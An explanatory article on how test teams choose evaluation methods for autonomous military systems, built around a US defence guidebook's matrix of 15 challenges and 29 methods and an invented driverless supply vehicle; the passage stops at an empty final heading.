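# Choosing test and evaluation methods for autonomous military systems

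## What autonomous military systems change about testing

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a system does before people depend on it. Testing gathers data on the system's behaviour, and evaluation is the judgement of what the data mean for a decision, such as whether to change the design or field the system. Most established methods were developed for equipment with a human operator, who could notice a surprise and adapt to it. An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without continuous human control. Its testers have to examine how it makes decisions as well as how its machinery works, in far more situations than they could stage.

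The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) matches 29 test methods to 15 kinds of difficulty. According to the department, no single method yields enough evidence to justify confidence in a system, so each test team has to choose and combine several. The choice should depend on which parts of ordinary testing no longer work when a system is autonomous.

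### Who tests, and for which decisions

The developer's engineers first test their own components and prototypes. Government developmental testers look for faults and check requirements during design and development. Operational testers then give the system to typical users in realistic conditions and judge whether it is fit for its mission. Each military service has its own test teams, and two Pentagon offices oversee them. The developmental office, which is under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the guidebook. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, heads the other office, which is independent of the programmes it judges.

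Early test results change requirements and designs. Later results go to the official who decides whether a programme may proceed, and then to the commanders who decide where to use the system. Under Department of Defense policy, developmental testers are already supposed to start while the requirements are being written, so that the requirements are measurable and achievable, but the department concedes that testers have often had little part in that stage. Leaving them out causes more problems with an autonomous system, because the means of testing it, such as access to its internal data, have to be part of the design.

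### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

The difference between autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) matters for testers, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine. AI is one means of carrying out that task. An AI-enabled system, in which AI performs at least one function, may have no autonomy, such as software that sorts photographs for an analyst. An autonomous system may also run entirely on hand-written rules, without any AI.

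Testers can score an AI component by itself, for example by the share of obstacles it recognises in a set of images, but they have to judge an autonomous system by whether its hardware, software and people together accomplish the mission. The Department of Defense compares the component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test on the bench and then again in flight as part of the whole aircraft.

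Identifying which programmes need this treatment is hard. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research body that works for the Pentagon, describes a case in which the department's AI centre asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None reported that they did, but the centre's own count was several hundred. Budgets and politics may partly explain the lack of reports. The study proposes a definition that testers can apply themselves, which covers anything that makes decisions from information about its environment, within the limits of a specific task.

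An invented example, with invented figures, makes the consequences easier to follow. An unarmed, driverless supply vehicle carries cargo on roads and tracks between a depot and forward positions. An obstacle detector trained on labelled images identifies what lies ahead. The vehicle's top speed is 10 metres per second (36 km/h). One supervisor watches four such vehicles from a control post and can step in when something looks wrong.

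### Four steps of test planning, and what happens to each

Porter and colleagues reduce ordinary test planning to four steps. Testers identify the tasks the system is meant to do, the measurable outcomes of those tasks, the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and the test points, which are the combinations of conditions to run so that testers can infer performance across the rest. In their view, AI and autonomy "do not change these basic steps", but they do change how well the standard techniques for each step work.

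The steps are manageable for a lorry with a driver. The task is to move a load over a distance, the outcomes are time, fuel and breakdowns, and the conditions are slope, surface, weight and temperature. A few dozen runs may be enough, because testers can use physics to infer results for conditions they didn't test. If the lorry brakes safely at 5 and at 10 metres per second, it will very probably brake safely at 7.

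**Tasks.** When a vehicle has no driver, the machine must do everything the driver did without being told, such as noticing soft ground, waiting for a flock of sheep, and understanding a soldier's raised hand. Military planning documents leave these tasks out because people infer them, and they are difficult to write down. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who specify that a robot arm must avoid objects while it grasps a tool. They may write two contradictory rules (touch no objects, grasp the tool), attach a list of forbidden objects that can never be complete, or drop the behaviour from the specification as untestable. The requirement "The vehicle shall avoid obstacles" has similar problems, because tall grass on a track is not an obstacle unless someone is lying in it.

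A system's tasks also change after purchase. Aircrews worked out how to use the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. An autonomous system has no crew to develop a new technique and discover its limits, so testers will probably have to show that a new use works.

Delivery times and collisions are still easy to measure, but they are poor measures of the quality of a decision. If the supply vehicle fails to detect a person beside the track and misses them by a metre, it gets the same collision count as a vehicle that saw the person and left room. A long halt in front of a doubtful bridge might be good judgement or a fault. Porter and colleagues call for measures of intermediate success and methods that can "differentiate brilliance from blunders", and they present both as research still to be done.

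Light, sun angle, rain, vegetation, surface, traffic, animals, bystanders, enemy action and friendly vehicles can all alter what an autonomous system perceives and therefore what it does. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations of these conditions could easily reach billions to trillions. For example, twenty factors with three settings each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion combinations, and twenty-six give about 2.5 trillion. Testing the smaller set at one run a minute, day and night, would take more than 6,600 years.

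When vehicles had human drivers, testers could leave most variation in conditions, such as the angle of the sun, untested because the driver dealt with it. They also had a fair idea of which factors mattered, which they may not have with a learned component. For example, a vision system might have learned to treat a certain shade of red as a stop sign, whatever the shape, and halt the vehicle whenever that shade appears. Testers might miss this because few engineers would think to list the colour of parked cars as a test condition.

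Autonomy disrupts **test points** the most, since the other three steps exist to make this one possible. The supply vehicle's brakes still follow known physical laws, but no comparable law describes how its obstacle detector behaves. A detector that works at noon and at dusk may still fail at four in the afternoon, with the sun low over wet gravel. Repeating the same run a hundred times shows how much the results vary in that condition but very little about any other. Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot draw inferences about situations they have not tried unless they have some account of how the system reaches its decisions.

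Every test method involves a trade-off between breadth and realism, which causes most of the difficulty in choosing methods. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations, above all simulation, do so by simplifying, which makes them less accurate. The most accurate methods, such as operational trials with real units, are slow and expensive and cover only a few situations.

Removing the operator also removes a safeguard. A driver could refuse a slope that looked unsafe, even if the vehicle was specified to handle it. The Department of Defense describes a shift of safety responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It adds that, as a result, tests may have to take place before anyone fully understands the hazards, which would make the tests themselves a source of danger.

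Keeping a person nominally in charge does not restore what the driver provided. In missile defence, an operator can have too little time to exercise judgement, and so either trusts the system blindly or refuses to trust it. The problem is milder for the supply vehicle's supervisor, but if they divide their attention evenly among four vehicles, each goes unwatched for 45 seconds of every minute, long enough to travel 450 metres at top speed.

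### What US policy requires

Three documents matter most, and they differ in force.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was issued in 2012 and lightly revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon must pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Changes made after the first operational test must also be tested to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive does not bind the supply vehicle, which is unarmed, but the Department of Defense recommends the same principles for all autonomous systems.

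The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether or not they carry weapons. Operational testers must hold an independent test set that shares no item with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. For the supply vehicle, that would mean obstacle images from realistic missions, including some unlike anything in the training set. Testers must also evaluate the AI model inside the complete system, and judge how well users can predict the system's actions and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly. The programme manager must set criteria for when a fielded system needs new testing.

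The manual leaves a large gap by deliberately excluding reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures for them mature. It covers a detector trained on labelled images, but a version of the supply vehicle that learned to drive by trial and reward in simulation would raise questions the manual does not cover.

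The September 2025 guidebook is advice, "not a directive" according to its scope statement, and a programme manager may decline any of its 29 methods. The department does not claim that these methods are enough to guarantee success.

### The documents and offices in 2026

The policy surrounding the directive has been changing. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating the department's definitions, amid continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Spanish version of the Bloomberg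 report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, mentions a presidential memorandum from early June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. That period ended in early September, so a test team should confirm which text is in force before planning around the 2023 version.

Responsibility for buying and managing these systems is also changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to create a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department. The developmental test office continues under the department's newer name, the Department of War. The department's *Autonomous Systems* page describes more than ten years of work on testing autonomy, with workshops in 2015, 2019 and 2022.

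The operational test office has shrunk sharply since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, citing a review that found redundant functions not required by statute. The office had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Larger figures for the cut also circulate, partly because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted authorised posts rather than staff and so started from 126 civilians.

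According to the GAO's June 2026 audit, as summarised in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office had 45 positions by September 2025. Its oversight list, which had ranged from 237 to 266 programmes in earlier years, fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or they had been cancelled, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the staff cuts. The remaining staff told the auditors that they now covered more programmes, often outside their own field. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

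Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By August 2026 it had put its annual reports, including years of material that had long been public, behind a login that requires a department access card. A defence official said this was because adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps get critical deficiencies fixed before they injure or kill service members.

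An unarmed cargo vehicle is unlikely to rank high on a shortened oversight list, so its test team will probably have to choose most of the test methods with little review from above and defend those choices on its own.

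## The published lists of challenges and the methods set against them

The guidebook's 15 challenges and 29 methods follow about ten years of workshops. According to the Department of War, the first workshop was meant to identify what makes autonomous systems hard to test, and the later ones gathered lessons and best practices. The department's centre for statistical test design, the Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence, now leads an effort to continue that work.

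The lists from these years differ in length. The 2015 workshop listed eight challenge areas and the 2019 workshop ten, the Institute for Defense Analyses listed six core challenges in 2020, and the 2025 guidebook has 15. One author can split a difficulty that another treats as a whole, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that testers had found more problems. The Department of Defense accepts that other lists overlap with its own and considers the exact titles unimportant as long as they frame the issues.

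Testers have also disagreed about which difficulty is the worst. In January 2021, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on operational testing of AI. Participants said the worst difficulty was neglect of the human element, according to ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024). In surveys at the Pentagon's 2022 workshop, participants ranked safety as the worst. The difference may come from who attended. Operational testers watch typical users struggle with a system, while developmental testers often have to run it before anyone fully understands its hazards.

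Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, compiled the challenges that companies, universities and governments had identified, to prepare for a meeting between American and British officials. They found that the academic work relevant to defence concentrated on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a stated property. However, formal verification has one of the shorter rows in the guidebook's matrix.

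### Fifteen headings that overlap

Two of the guidebook's 15 challenges are "overarching", meaning they affect all testing of autonomous systems. One is the move to testing as a continuum. In the older arrangement, vendor, developmental and operational tests followed one another, and each mainly served a milestone decision. Software that changes weekly or even daily doesn't fit those stages. Testers have to deliver results fast enough to be useful without making them less credible.

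The other overarching challenge is the decision loop, which military writers divide into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The system's sensors observe, its software interprets their data against an internal picture of the world, and the system then chooses an action and carries it out. A small error early in the loop can become a large one later. If the supply vehicle's camera delivers its images 0.3 seconds late (an invented figure), a vehicle at top speed has travelled 3 metres when its obstacle detector receives them. The camera and the detector might each pass their own tests despite this delay.

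The other 13 challenges are more specific. The table below gives all 15, with the number of methods that the department matches to each.

| Challenge area | What makes testing hard | Methods matched, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing as a continuum | Software keeps changing, so testing cannot stop at fixed stages | 19 |
| Decision loop | Errors in sensing or interpretation grow as they pass into decisions and actions | 15 |
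| Requirements | Nobody can list in advance every situation in which a behaviour is right or wrong | 12 |
| Infrastructure | Test ranges suit older systems, and the few newer tools mostly serve a single programme | 6 |
| Personnel | Testers may not know autonomy, and autonomy engineers may not know military testing | 13 |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | An enemy can jam or falsify data links, or fool a learned component with small changes to its inputs | 14 |
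| Safety | Testers have to show that hazards are absent, and there is no operator as a last safeguard | 21 |
| Ethics | Principles such as "traceable" and "governable" have no established tests | 10 |
| Data | Realistic data on enemy behaviour are unavailable, and vendors may withhold their own data | 11 |
| Human-autonomy teaming | People and machines affect each other's behaviour, so testing either alone is not enough | 18 |
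| Black box components | Nobody can fully trace why a learned component produces a given output | 12 |
| Mission evolution | Commanders use the system for tasks or in places its designers did not plan for | 8 |
| Dynamic learning | The system goes on learning in the field, so a test result describes one moment | 10 |
| Test adequacy and coverage | There are far more combinations of conditions than anyone can run | 16 |
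| Integration and interoperability | Parts that work separately may fail together, or alongside other forces' systems | 15 |

One fault can fall under several of these headings. Suppose the supply vehicle fails to detect a soldier lying in tall grass. The engineers cannot say why the detector missed him (black box). The training images may have contained nobody lying down (data), and no test included the situation (coverage). The vehicle could have killed him (safety), and it gave its supervisor no warning (teaming). A team that assigned each fault to a single heading would miss most of what went wrong here.

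The guidebook covers transparency under black box components, hazards under safety, and human-machine interaction under human-autonomy teaming, but it also discusses parts of all three under other headings. It discusses a vendor's refusal to share training data under data, although the refusal also makes a component harder to understand. It lists the lack of equipment for running dangerous tests safely under infrastructure. It covers the supervisor's workload and trust under both the decision loop and teaming.

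### How the matrix is built

The challenge-method matrix has a row for each method and a column for each challenge. A cross means that the method helps address the challenge, but the department does not define this further. Crosses fill 200 of the 435 cells (46%).

The top three rows of the matrix hold the methods that the Department of Defense recommends for every autonomous system: an end-to-end process for organising the tests, statistical test design, and modelling and simulation. The department describes the other 26 in the order of a programme's stages, with seven for acquisition and development, six for test strategy, six for test planning, three for test execution and four for data analysis. The rows follow that order only until about halfway down, so a team looking for planning methods has to pick them out from the rest.

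The following extract has 15 of the 29 methods and the columns for transparency, hazards, human-machine interaction and test coverage. The last column counts the crosses across all 15 challenges.

| Method | Black box | Safety | Teaming | Coverage | Crosses, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end process, which organises the other methods | × | × | × | × | 15 |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment with simulation | × | × | × | × | 14 |
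| Assurance cases, which link claims to evidence | × | × | × | × | 13 |
| Runtime assurance, which relies on an onboard monitor | × | × | × | × | 12 |
| Cognitive instrumentation, which records the system's internal decisions | × | | × | | 10 |
| Human-autonomy team performance measures | | × | × | | 10 |
| Post-acceptance testing, after the forces have taken the system over | × | | | × | 9 |
| Statistical test design | | × | × | × | 8 |
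| System-theoretic process analysis, a search for hazards in how a system is controlled | | × | × | × | 8 |
| AI model testing, which scores a component by itself | × | | | | 6 |
| Adversarial testing, which probes for weaknesses | × | | | | 5 |
| Formal verification | | × | | × | 4 |
| Automated search for outliers and performance limits | × | × | | × | 3 |
| Modelling and simulation | | | | × | 2 |
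| Failure path testing, which follows how faults develop | | × | | × | 2 |

Among the remaining 14 methods, open system architecture has the most crosses, with ten. It gives a system modular parts and open interfaces, so testers can reach or replace individual components. Continuous testing and human performance standards have eight each. Three methods have six each: automatic domain randomization (varying simulated conditions at random), task-based certification, and curves that track risk and performance as the system matures. Four methods have five each: operational modelling, experimentation, mission-based testing, and surrogate platforms, which are stand-in vehicles that carry the software under test. Small-scale development, written autonomy requirements and the test user interface have four each. Code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest, has three.

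Safety has 21 crosses and infrastructure only six because nearly any test can expose a hazard, but a test method cannot replace missing ranges and simulators, which are mostly a matter of money. The higher total doesn't mean testers are closer to solving safety. The end-to-end process has a cross under infrastructure because it helps teams use their existing facilities efficiently.

### What happens when a team tries to use it

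Suppose the supply vehicle's team is most worried about the opaque obstacle detector, hazards and the supervisor. If it selects every method with a cross in at least one of those three columns of the matrix, it keeps 28 of the 29. It drops only modelling and simulation, which is one of the methods the vehicle most needs. The department recommends modelling and simulation for all autonomous systems, and values it partly because it lets testers try unsafe scenarios and study how people and machines interact.

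The opposite approach, looking for the smallest set of methods that covers every challenge, also goes wrong. The end-to-end process covers all 15 challenges by itself. If the team sets it aside as too general, two methods are still enough on paper, because live, virtual and constructive testing covers everything except data, which statistical test design covers. But a plan with only those two methods would include no hazard analysis, no separate test of the detector and no onboard monitor.

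Ranking the methods by their number of crosses does no better, because general methods tend to get more crosses. Five methods have crosses for all three of the team's main worries: the end-to-end process, open system architecture, assurance cases, runtime assurance, and live, virtual and constructive testing. Only the last is a test in the ordinary sense. An assurance case organizes evidence from other methods, so a team that chose from the top of the ranking could have a well-structured argument with very little evidence behind it. The team might learn more about whether the vehicle is safe from failure path testing, which has two crosses.

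Blank cells are harder to interpret than crosses. Formal verification has no cross under black box components, which makes sense because a proof needs a precise model, while the patterns that a learned component uses depend on its training data and may be impossible to examine directly. Yet in its account of the end-to-end process, the department recommends mathematical analysis of AI algorithms where possible. The blank probably means that formal verification seldom helps with opaque components, not that it never can.

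Statistical test design also has a blank in the black box column, which is difficult to defend. The department explains that two uncertainties about a learned component, how representative its data are and how well engineers chose the model, "can be measured statistically only by extensive testing". Statistical test design is meant for planning such tests, but a team that relied on the black box column alone would miss it.

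The guidebook also contains conflicting versions of the pairings. In the matrix, the end-to-end process has 15 crosses. The department's description of the process names six challenges that the process helps with: testing as a continuum, the decision loop, requirements, infrastructure, safety and data. It omits opaque components and human-autonomy teaming. The department also ends its discussion of each challenge with a list of useful methods, and none of the 15 lists includes the process.

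Those lists give 175 pairings, all of which are among the 200 marked with crosses in the matrix. Of the 25 extra crosses, 15 are for the end-to-end process, six for human performance standards and three for small-scale development. The last pairs automatic domain randomization with black box components. Someone may have added these rows or crosses late without updating the lists. A team should treat a cross that appears only in the matrix as a suggestion and look for the reasoning behind it before spending money on the method.

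Part of the trouble with the end-to-end process is that, unlike the other rows, it is what the department calls a framework for applying many of the other methods. It can draw on 11 techniques. Several of them, including formal analysis and onboard monitoring, appear twice in the matrix because they also have their own rows. Others have no row, so a reader of the matrix would miss processor-in-the-loop testing, for example. In this test, which is important for moving vehicles, engineers run the software on the computer it will use in the field to check that its decisions arrive in time.

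The crosses also don't show which challenges matter most for a method or what each method contributes. The department writes that test coverage is the most important challenge statistical test design can address, but the method has the same cross for coverage as for ethics. Live, virtual and constructive testing and simulation both have a cross for coverage, though simulation supplies the breadth and the department uses mixed tests to check whether the simulated results hold under more realistic conditions.

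The matrix also omits the methods' drawbacks and shows only their benefits. The end-to-end process needs considerable expertise, staff and equipment, and statistical test design needs time at the start and people trained in statistics. The department gives these drawbacks, along with the methods' limits and assumptions, in its descriptions of the methods.

A grid of separate cells also cannot show how one choice changes another. If the supply vehicle carries a validated runtime monitor that can stop it before it does something unsafe, the department would accept weaker evidence about the rest of its software for certification. Paying for the monitor could therefore save money on other tests. The saving depends on the monitor being sound, so the team has to test it more thoroughly.

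The matrix works better as a reminder than as a way to choose methods. A team can draft its own plan, read down the columns that matter most, and ask about each method it left out. For instance, it would see that post-acceptance testing has a cross for black box components, and might realise that it had not arranged to collect data on the detector once the vehicles were in use. The detailed descriptions would then help it decide whether the omission was justified.

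### How other frameworks divide the problem

The department's 2024 manual on operational testing sets requirements, while the guidebook offers options. Comparing the two reveals another gap in the matrix. The manual requires an independent test set and evaluation of the model inside the complete system, and both requirements call for AI model testing. The matrix has no cross for that method under data or integration, so the supply vehicle's team could follow those two columns carefully and still miss it.

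The two documents can leave a gap for learning systems. The guidebook's column for dynamic learning covers systems that keep changing their own software in the field. In the department's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then refuse to cross passable brown ground. The manual leaves out the version of the supply vehicle trained by trial and reward in simulation. If that version stopped learning before it reached the troops, it would not fit the dynamic learning column either, and its testers would have to start from the black box column.

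The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has a framework for human-machine interaction. According to the Department of Defense, it matches 13 concepts from human-systems integration (the study of how people and equipment work together) to stages of the decision loop. This can be more useful than a single column for teaming. The supply vehicle's supervisor might not know what the vehicle has seen or what it will do next, and each problem needs a different display change and a different test.

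Participants in the 2021 workshop chose only two challenges as the most critical, and ARLIS published nine recommendations for those two, along with one gap that remained open. A short ranked list leaves out a great deal, but a team with little money can use it to decide where to begin, which it can't do with 200 crosses that all carry equal weight.

The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not act physically, which a team could overlook. If the depot used AI software to advise its staff on which of the four vehicles to send, the guidebook would not cover that software, even though bad advice could put a vehicle on a road it cannot handle. The team would need to consult the department's separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems, issued in February 2025, for the advisory software and then test the software and the vehicles together.

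## How to choose a set of methods for one system

An autonomous system may contain a single AI component or dozens that depend on each other, so the Department of Defense expects test engineers to tailor their methods to it. Since the matrix rules out very little by itself, a team should first settle what it needs to know:

1. Name the decision that the tests will inform.
2. Write down the claims behind that decision, in a form that a test could contradict.
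3. Rank the challenge areas by how badly each could mislead the person who decides.
4. Use the matrix to draw up a shortlist of methods for the areas at the top.
5. Strike out the methods that the team cannot carry out or afford.
6. Assemble a set in which each method covers a blind spot of another.
7. Fix the order of the tests, and the results that will end them.

The department's advice on planning an individual test similarly starts with the concerns of the people who will use the results, and the table of test conditions comes near the end.

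### The decision and its claims

Test results can be accurate and still have little bearing on the decision. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on an October 2026 letter by Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. They wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it drops. If nobody walks across the course during a competition between cargo vehicles, the results can show which vehicle delivers the most but not whether it is safe around people on foot.

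Suppose an official has to decide whether four supply vehicles may carry cargo for six months on one 30-kilometre route, with one supervisor. Soldiers and villagers also walk along this route. (The details and figures of the vehicle's tests are invented throughout.)

The claim "The vehicle detects people reliably" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. According to the Department of Defense, requirements for autonomy should state which decisions the machine has to make, what information it needs, how to judge a decision, and in which conditions it will make them. The supply vehicle has to decide whether to slow down or stop for a person. It needs information about where the person is and where they are heading. A good decision keeps the vehicle at least 2 metres from the person, by day or night, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. The claim might then be that the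 moving vehicle comes within 2 metres of a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters on this route.

If the way the vehicle completes a task affects other people, that behaviour also needs its own claim, because a vehicle that always arrived on time by forcing villagers off the track would still meet a requirement about delivery times.

### Which difficulties could mislead the decision

The team can rank the challenge areas by asking, for each one, whether the official would make the wrong choice if that difficulty spoiled the results and nobody noticed. Test coverage ranks high for the supply vehicle because good results from a dry summer could hide poor performance in winter. Black box components also rank high because the engineers can't say which winter conditions would impair the obstacle detector, as does human-autonomy teaming because the official is counting on the supervisor to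 step in. Dynamic learning doesn't apply because this detector doesn't learn in the field. Mission evolution matters little during six months on one route, but it would matter more if a commander asked for a second route.

The ranking depends as much on the decision as on the vehicle. If the official only had to decide whether to pay for another prototype, vague requirements and badly matched components would matter more, and the supervisor's workload could be assessed later.

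Shortages of personnel and infrastructure need different treatment because managers have to resolve them. If nobody on the team can interpret the detector's training records, the programme manager has to hire or borrow someone who can. The manager may also have to find another test track if the only suitable one is booked for a year. These shortages still limit which methods are feasible, so the team considers them again when it screens its shortlist.

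Ethics is partly measurable. In the matrix, ten methods have a cross for ethics, including statistical test design, onboard monitors and the recording of internal decisions, but they help only once someone has turned a principle into a quantity. For "traceable", that could be the share of unexpected stops whose cause an investigator can find in the vehicle's records. For "governable", it could be the time from the supervisor's stop command to a standstill. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends defining such quantities, and its *Safe and Effective* (2025) uses "equitability" as the example of a principle that needs performance parameters. On the supply vehicle's route, testers could measure equitability by comparing how often the detector misses soldiers in uniform with how often it misses villagers in local dress.

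Commanders and officials, with legal advice, have to judge how large a difference is tolerable and whether an army should send driverless vehicles through a village to spare its own drivers from ambush. No measurement can settle either question. If the team marked ethics as covered because it had used several of the ten methods, the official might not realise that a judgement was still needed.

### Four questions that methods answer

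The shortlist will still be long, and its methods produce very different kinds of evidence. Sorting them by the question each one helps to answer makes them easier to match to the claims.

| Question | Methods that help answer it | What the team gets | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | Statistical test design, AI model testing, simulation, mission-based testing | A failure rate for the sampled conditions, with a margin of error | What happens in conditions nobody sampled |
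| Can it ever fail in this way? | Formal verification, automated search for outliers, adversarial testing, failure path testing | An example of a failure, or (from formal verification only) a proof that a model of the system has none | How often the failure would occur in service |
| Why did it do that? | Cognitive instrumentation, decision models (simplified accounts of what drives the system's choices) | The inputs and internal steps behind an action | Whether the action was a good one |
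| What do operators understand and do? | Human-autonomy team performance measures, mixed tests with people in simulators | Response times, errors and interventions | How the system behaves when nobody steps in |

Onboard monitors and assurance cases answer none of these questions. Both may belong in the plan, but neither can replace a test.

Teams draw bad conclusions when they confuse whether a failure can happen with how often it happens. If an automated search finds 40 ways to make the vehicle hit a simulated pedestrian, the team still doesn't know how often the vehicle would hit one on the road, because the search was designed to find failures. Thousands of runs without a failure also don't prove that one is impossible.

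Habit can also lead a team to answer the wrong question. Testers who have spent years on lorries know how to run a reliability trial, so they might drive the supply vehicle for 5,000 kilometres and count the breakdowns. They would learn a lot about the engine and brakes, but if only six people crossed the road during the trial, they would learn almost nothing about how the vehicle responds to people.

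The usual mistake in evaluating operators is to survey them when the claim is about their behaviour. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed dogfighting software that easily beat a human pilot in simulation, then flew it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could take over. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, said the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation led the test pilots to switch the software off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The pilots often switched it off too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to an account of the CNAS report in the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

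A questionnaire might have picked up the pilots' distrust. To find out whether the distrust was justified, testers would have to record each intervention and work out what the aircraft would have done without it. The supply vehicle's supervisor could report complete trust in the vehicles and still miss a third of their calls for help. The team should measure what the supervisor does and use a survey to ask the supervisor why.

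It also helps to compare the supervisor and vehicles with a baseline. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, has asked companies for a system that tests people alone, AI alone and the two together. For the supply vehicle, the obvious baseline is four lorries with drivers on the same route. The comparison would show the official whether the lorries deliver as much with fewer near misses.

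### Screening the shortlist

Lack of access to the software can rule out a method regardless of its merits. Context-independent testing, for example, uses an automated tool to search the source code for inputs that would lead to an unacceptable decision, so a team without the code can't do it. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions have already prevented testers from seeing inside several otherwise transparent systems, and they want testers to have rights to the decision software and the data it generates. CNAS recommends that contracts require disclosure, including of which parts of a system use AI.

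A team that arrives after the contract is signed may have to judge the system by its observable behaviour alone. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) explores ways to evaluate AI when testers know little or nothing about its algorithms. Such testing can still yield a failure rate, but it gives the team much weaker grounds for predicting how the system will behave in a new situation.

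The methods a team can use depend on the stage of development, because some need software, vehicles or data that don't exist yet. The team can score the obstacle detector as soon as it has the software and some images, and it can put the software on a stand-in vehicle before the real one is ready. Data from vehicles in service come too late for the first approval, though they could support the next one.

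Sending people into the vehicle's path would be the most direct test, but it is too dangerous. Dummies are safer but less realistic. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues suggest a scheme modelled on the training of hospital doctors. The military would first field the least risky function under supervision. Meanwhile, the system would record what it would have done in riskier situations, and testers would use those records to decide when to allow it more freedom.

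The supply vehicle could drive itself on empty stretches of road. In the village, a driver could take over while the software logged when it would have braked. The team could use the log to check whether the software detected a child at the roadside, but would need another test to find out how a child reacts to a vehicle with no driver.

How long a test takes often depends on how rare a failure the team is trying to rule out. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters with 95% confidence, the team needs 2,995 encounters without a failure. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of getting through that many (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05). At ten minutes for each live encounter with a dummy, the test would take about 500 hours. The result would hold only for the mix of conditions the team tested.

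The last check is realism, where cheap methods tend to do badly. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says range safety, security, cost and logistics all constrain live testing, and that simulations need rigorous validation before they can add credible results. CNAS (2024) calls for test plans to say when and how much testers will use simulation, and how they will validate it. If the team can't say how it will validate the simulation, it should use it to suggest live tests and leave its results out of the failure rate.

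### Limits from staff, metrics and safety rules

CNAS's 2025 report describes three limits that a single test team can do little about. One is staffing, where the shortage is more of knowledge than of people. Testers have built up institutional knowledge of crewed aircraft over many years but lack the equivalent for AI, so CNAS proposes that they share case studies of good practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that at the report's launch, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, raised the possibility of having qualified AI testers in individual units, because wartime updates may arrive within hours. The supply vehicle's team has to plan for the people it has now, so a simple test that its members can interpret may be more useful than a sophisticated one that only the vendor understands.

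Metrics limit the choice because a method is useful only if there is something meaningful to measure. CNAS warns that technical scores for a component or a system may not correlate with operational performance. For instance, the detector would score higher if it found more distant bushes, but the vehicle might perform worse because it stopped for all of them. CNAS wants programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators. This makes sense during development, but the team should freeze the metrics for the final tests, or it could choose whichever measure the vehicle passes.

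Safety rules for testing can exclude methods that would be acceptable for a machine with nobody inside. CNAS recommends broadening these rules because the risk to human life is different without a crew, even when a crash would be expensive. On a closed track, for example, the team could let an empty supply vehicle slide into a ditch to find out where its steering fails, but rules written for vehicles with drivers might require a range officer to stop the run before that point. The case for looser rules is much weaker on a public road, where people outside the vehicle are at risk.

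CNAS also wants the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools so that programmes don't each build their own. That would spare small teams one of their largest costs, but an error in a shared tool would affect every programme that used it.

### Alternating broad and accurate tests

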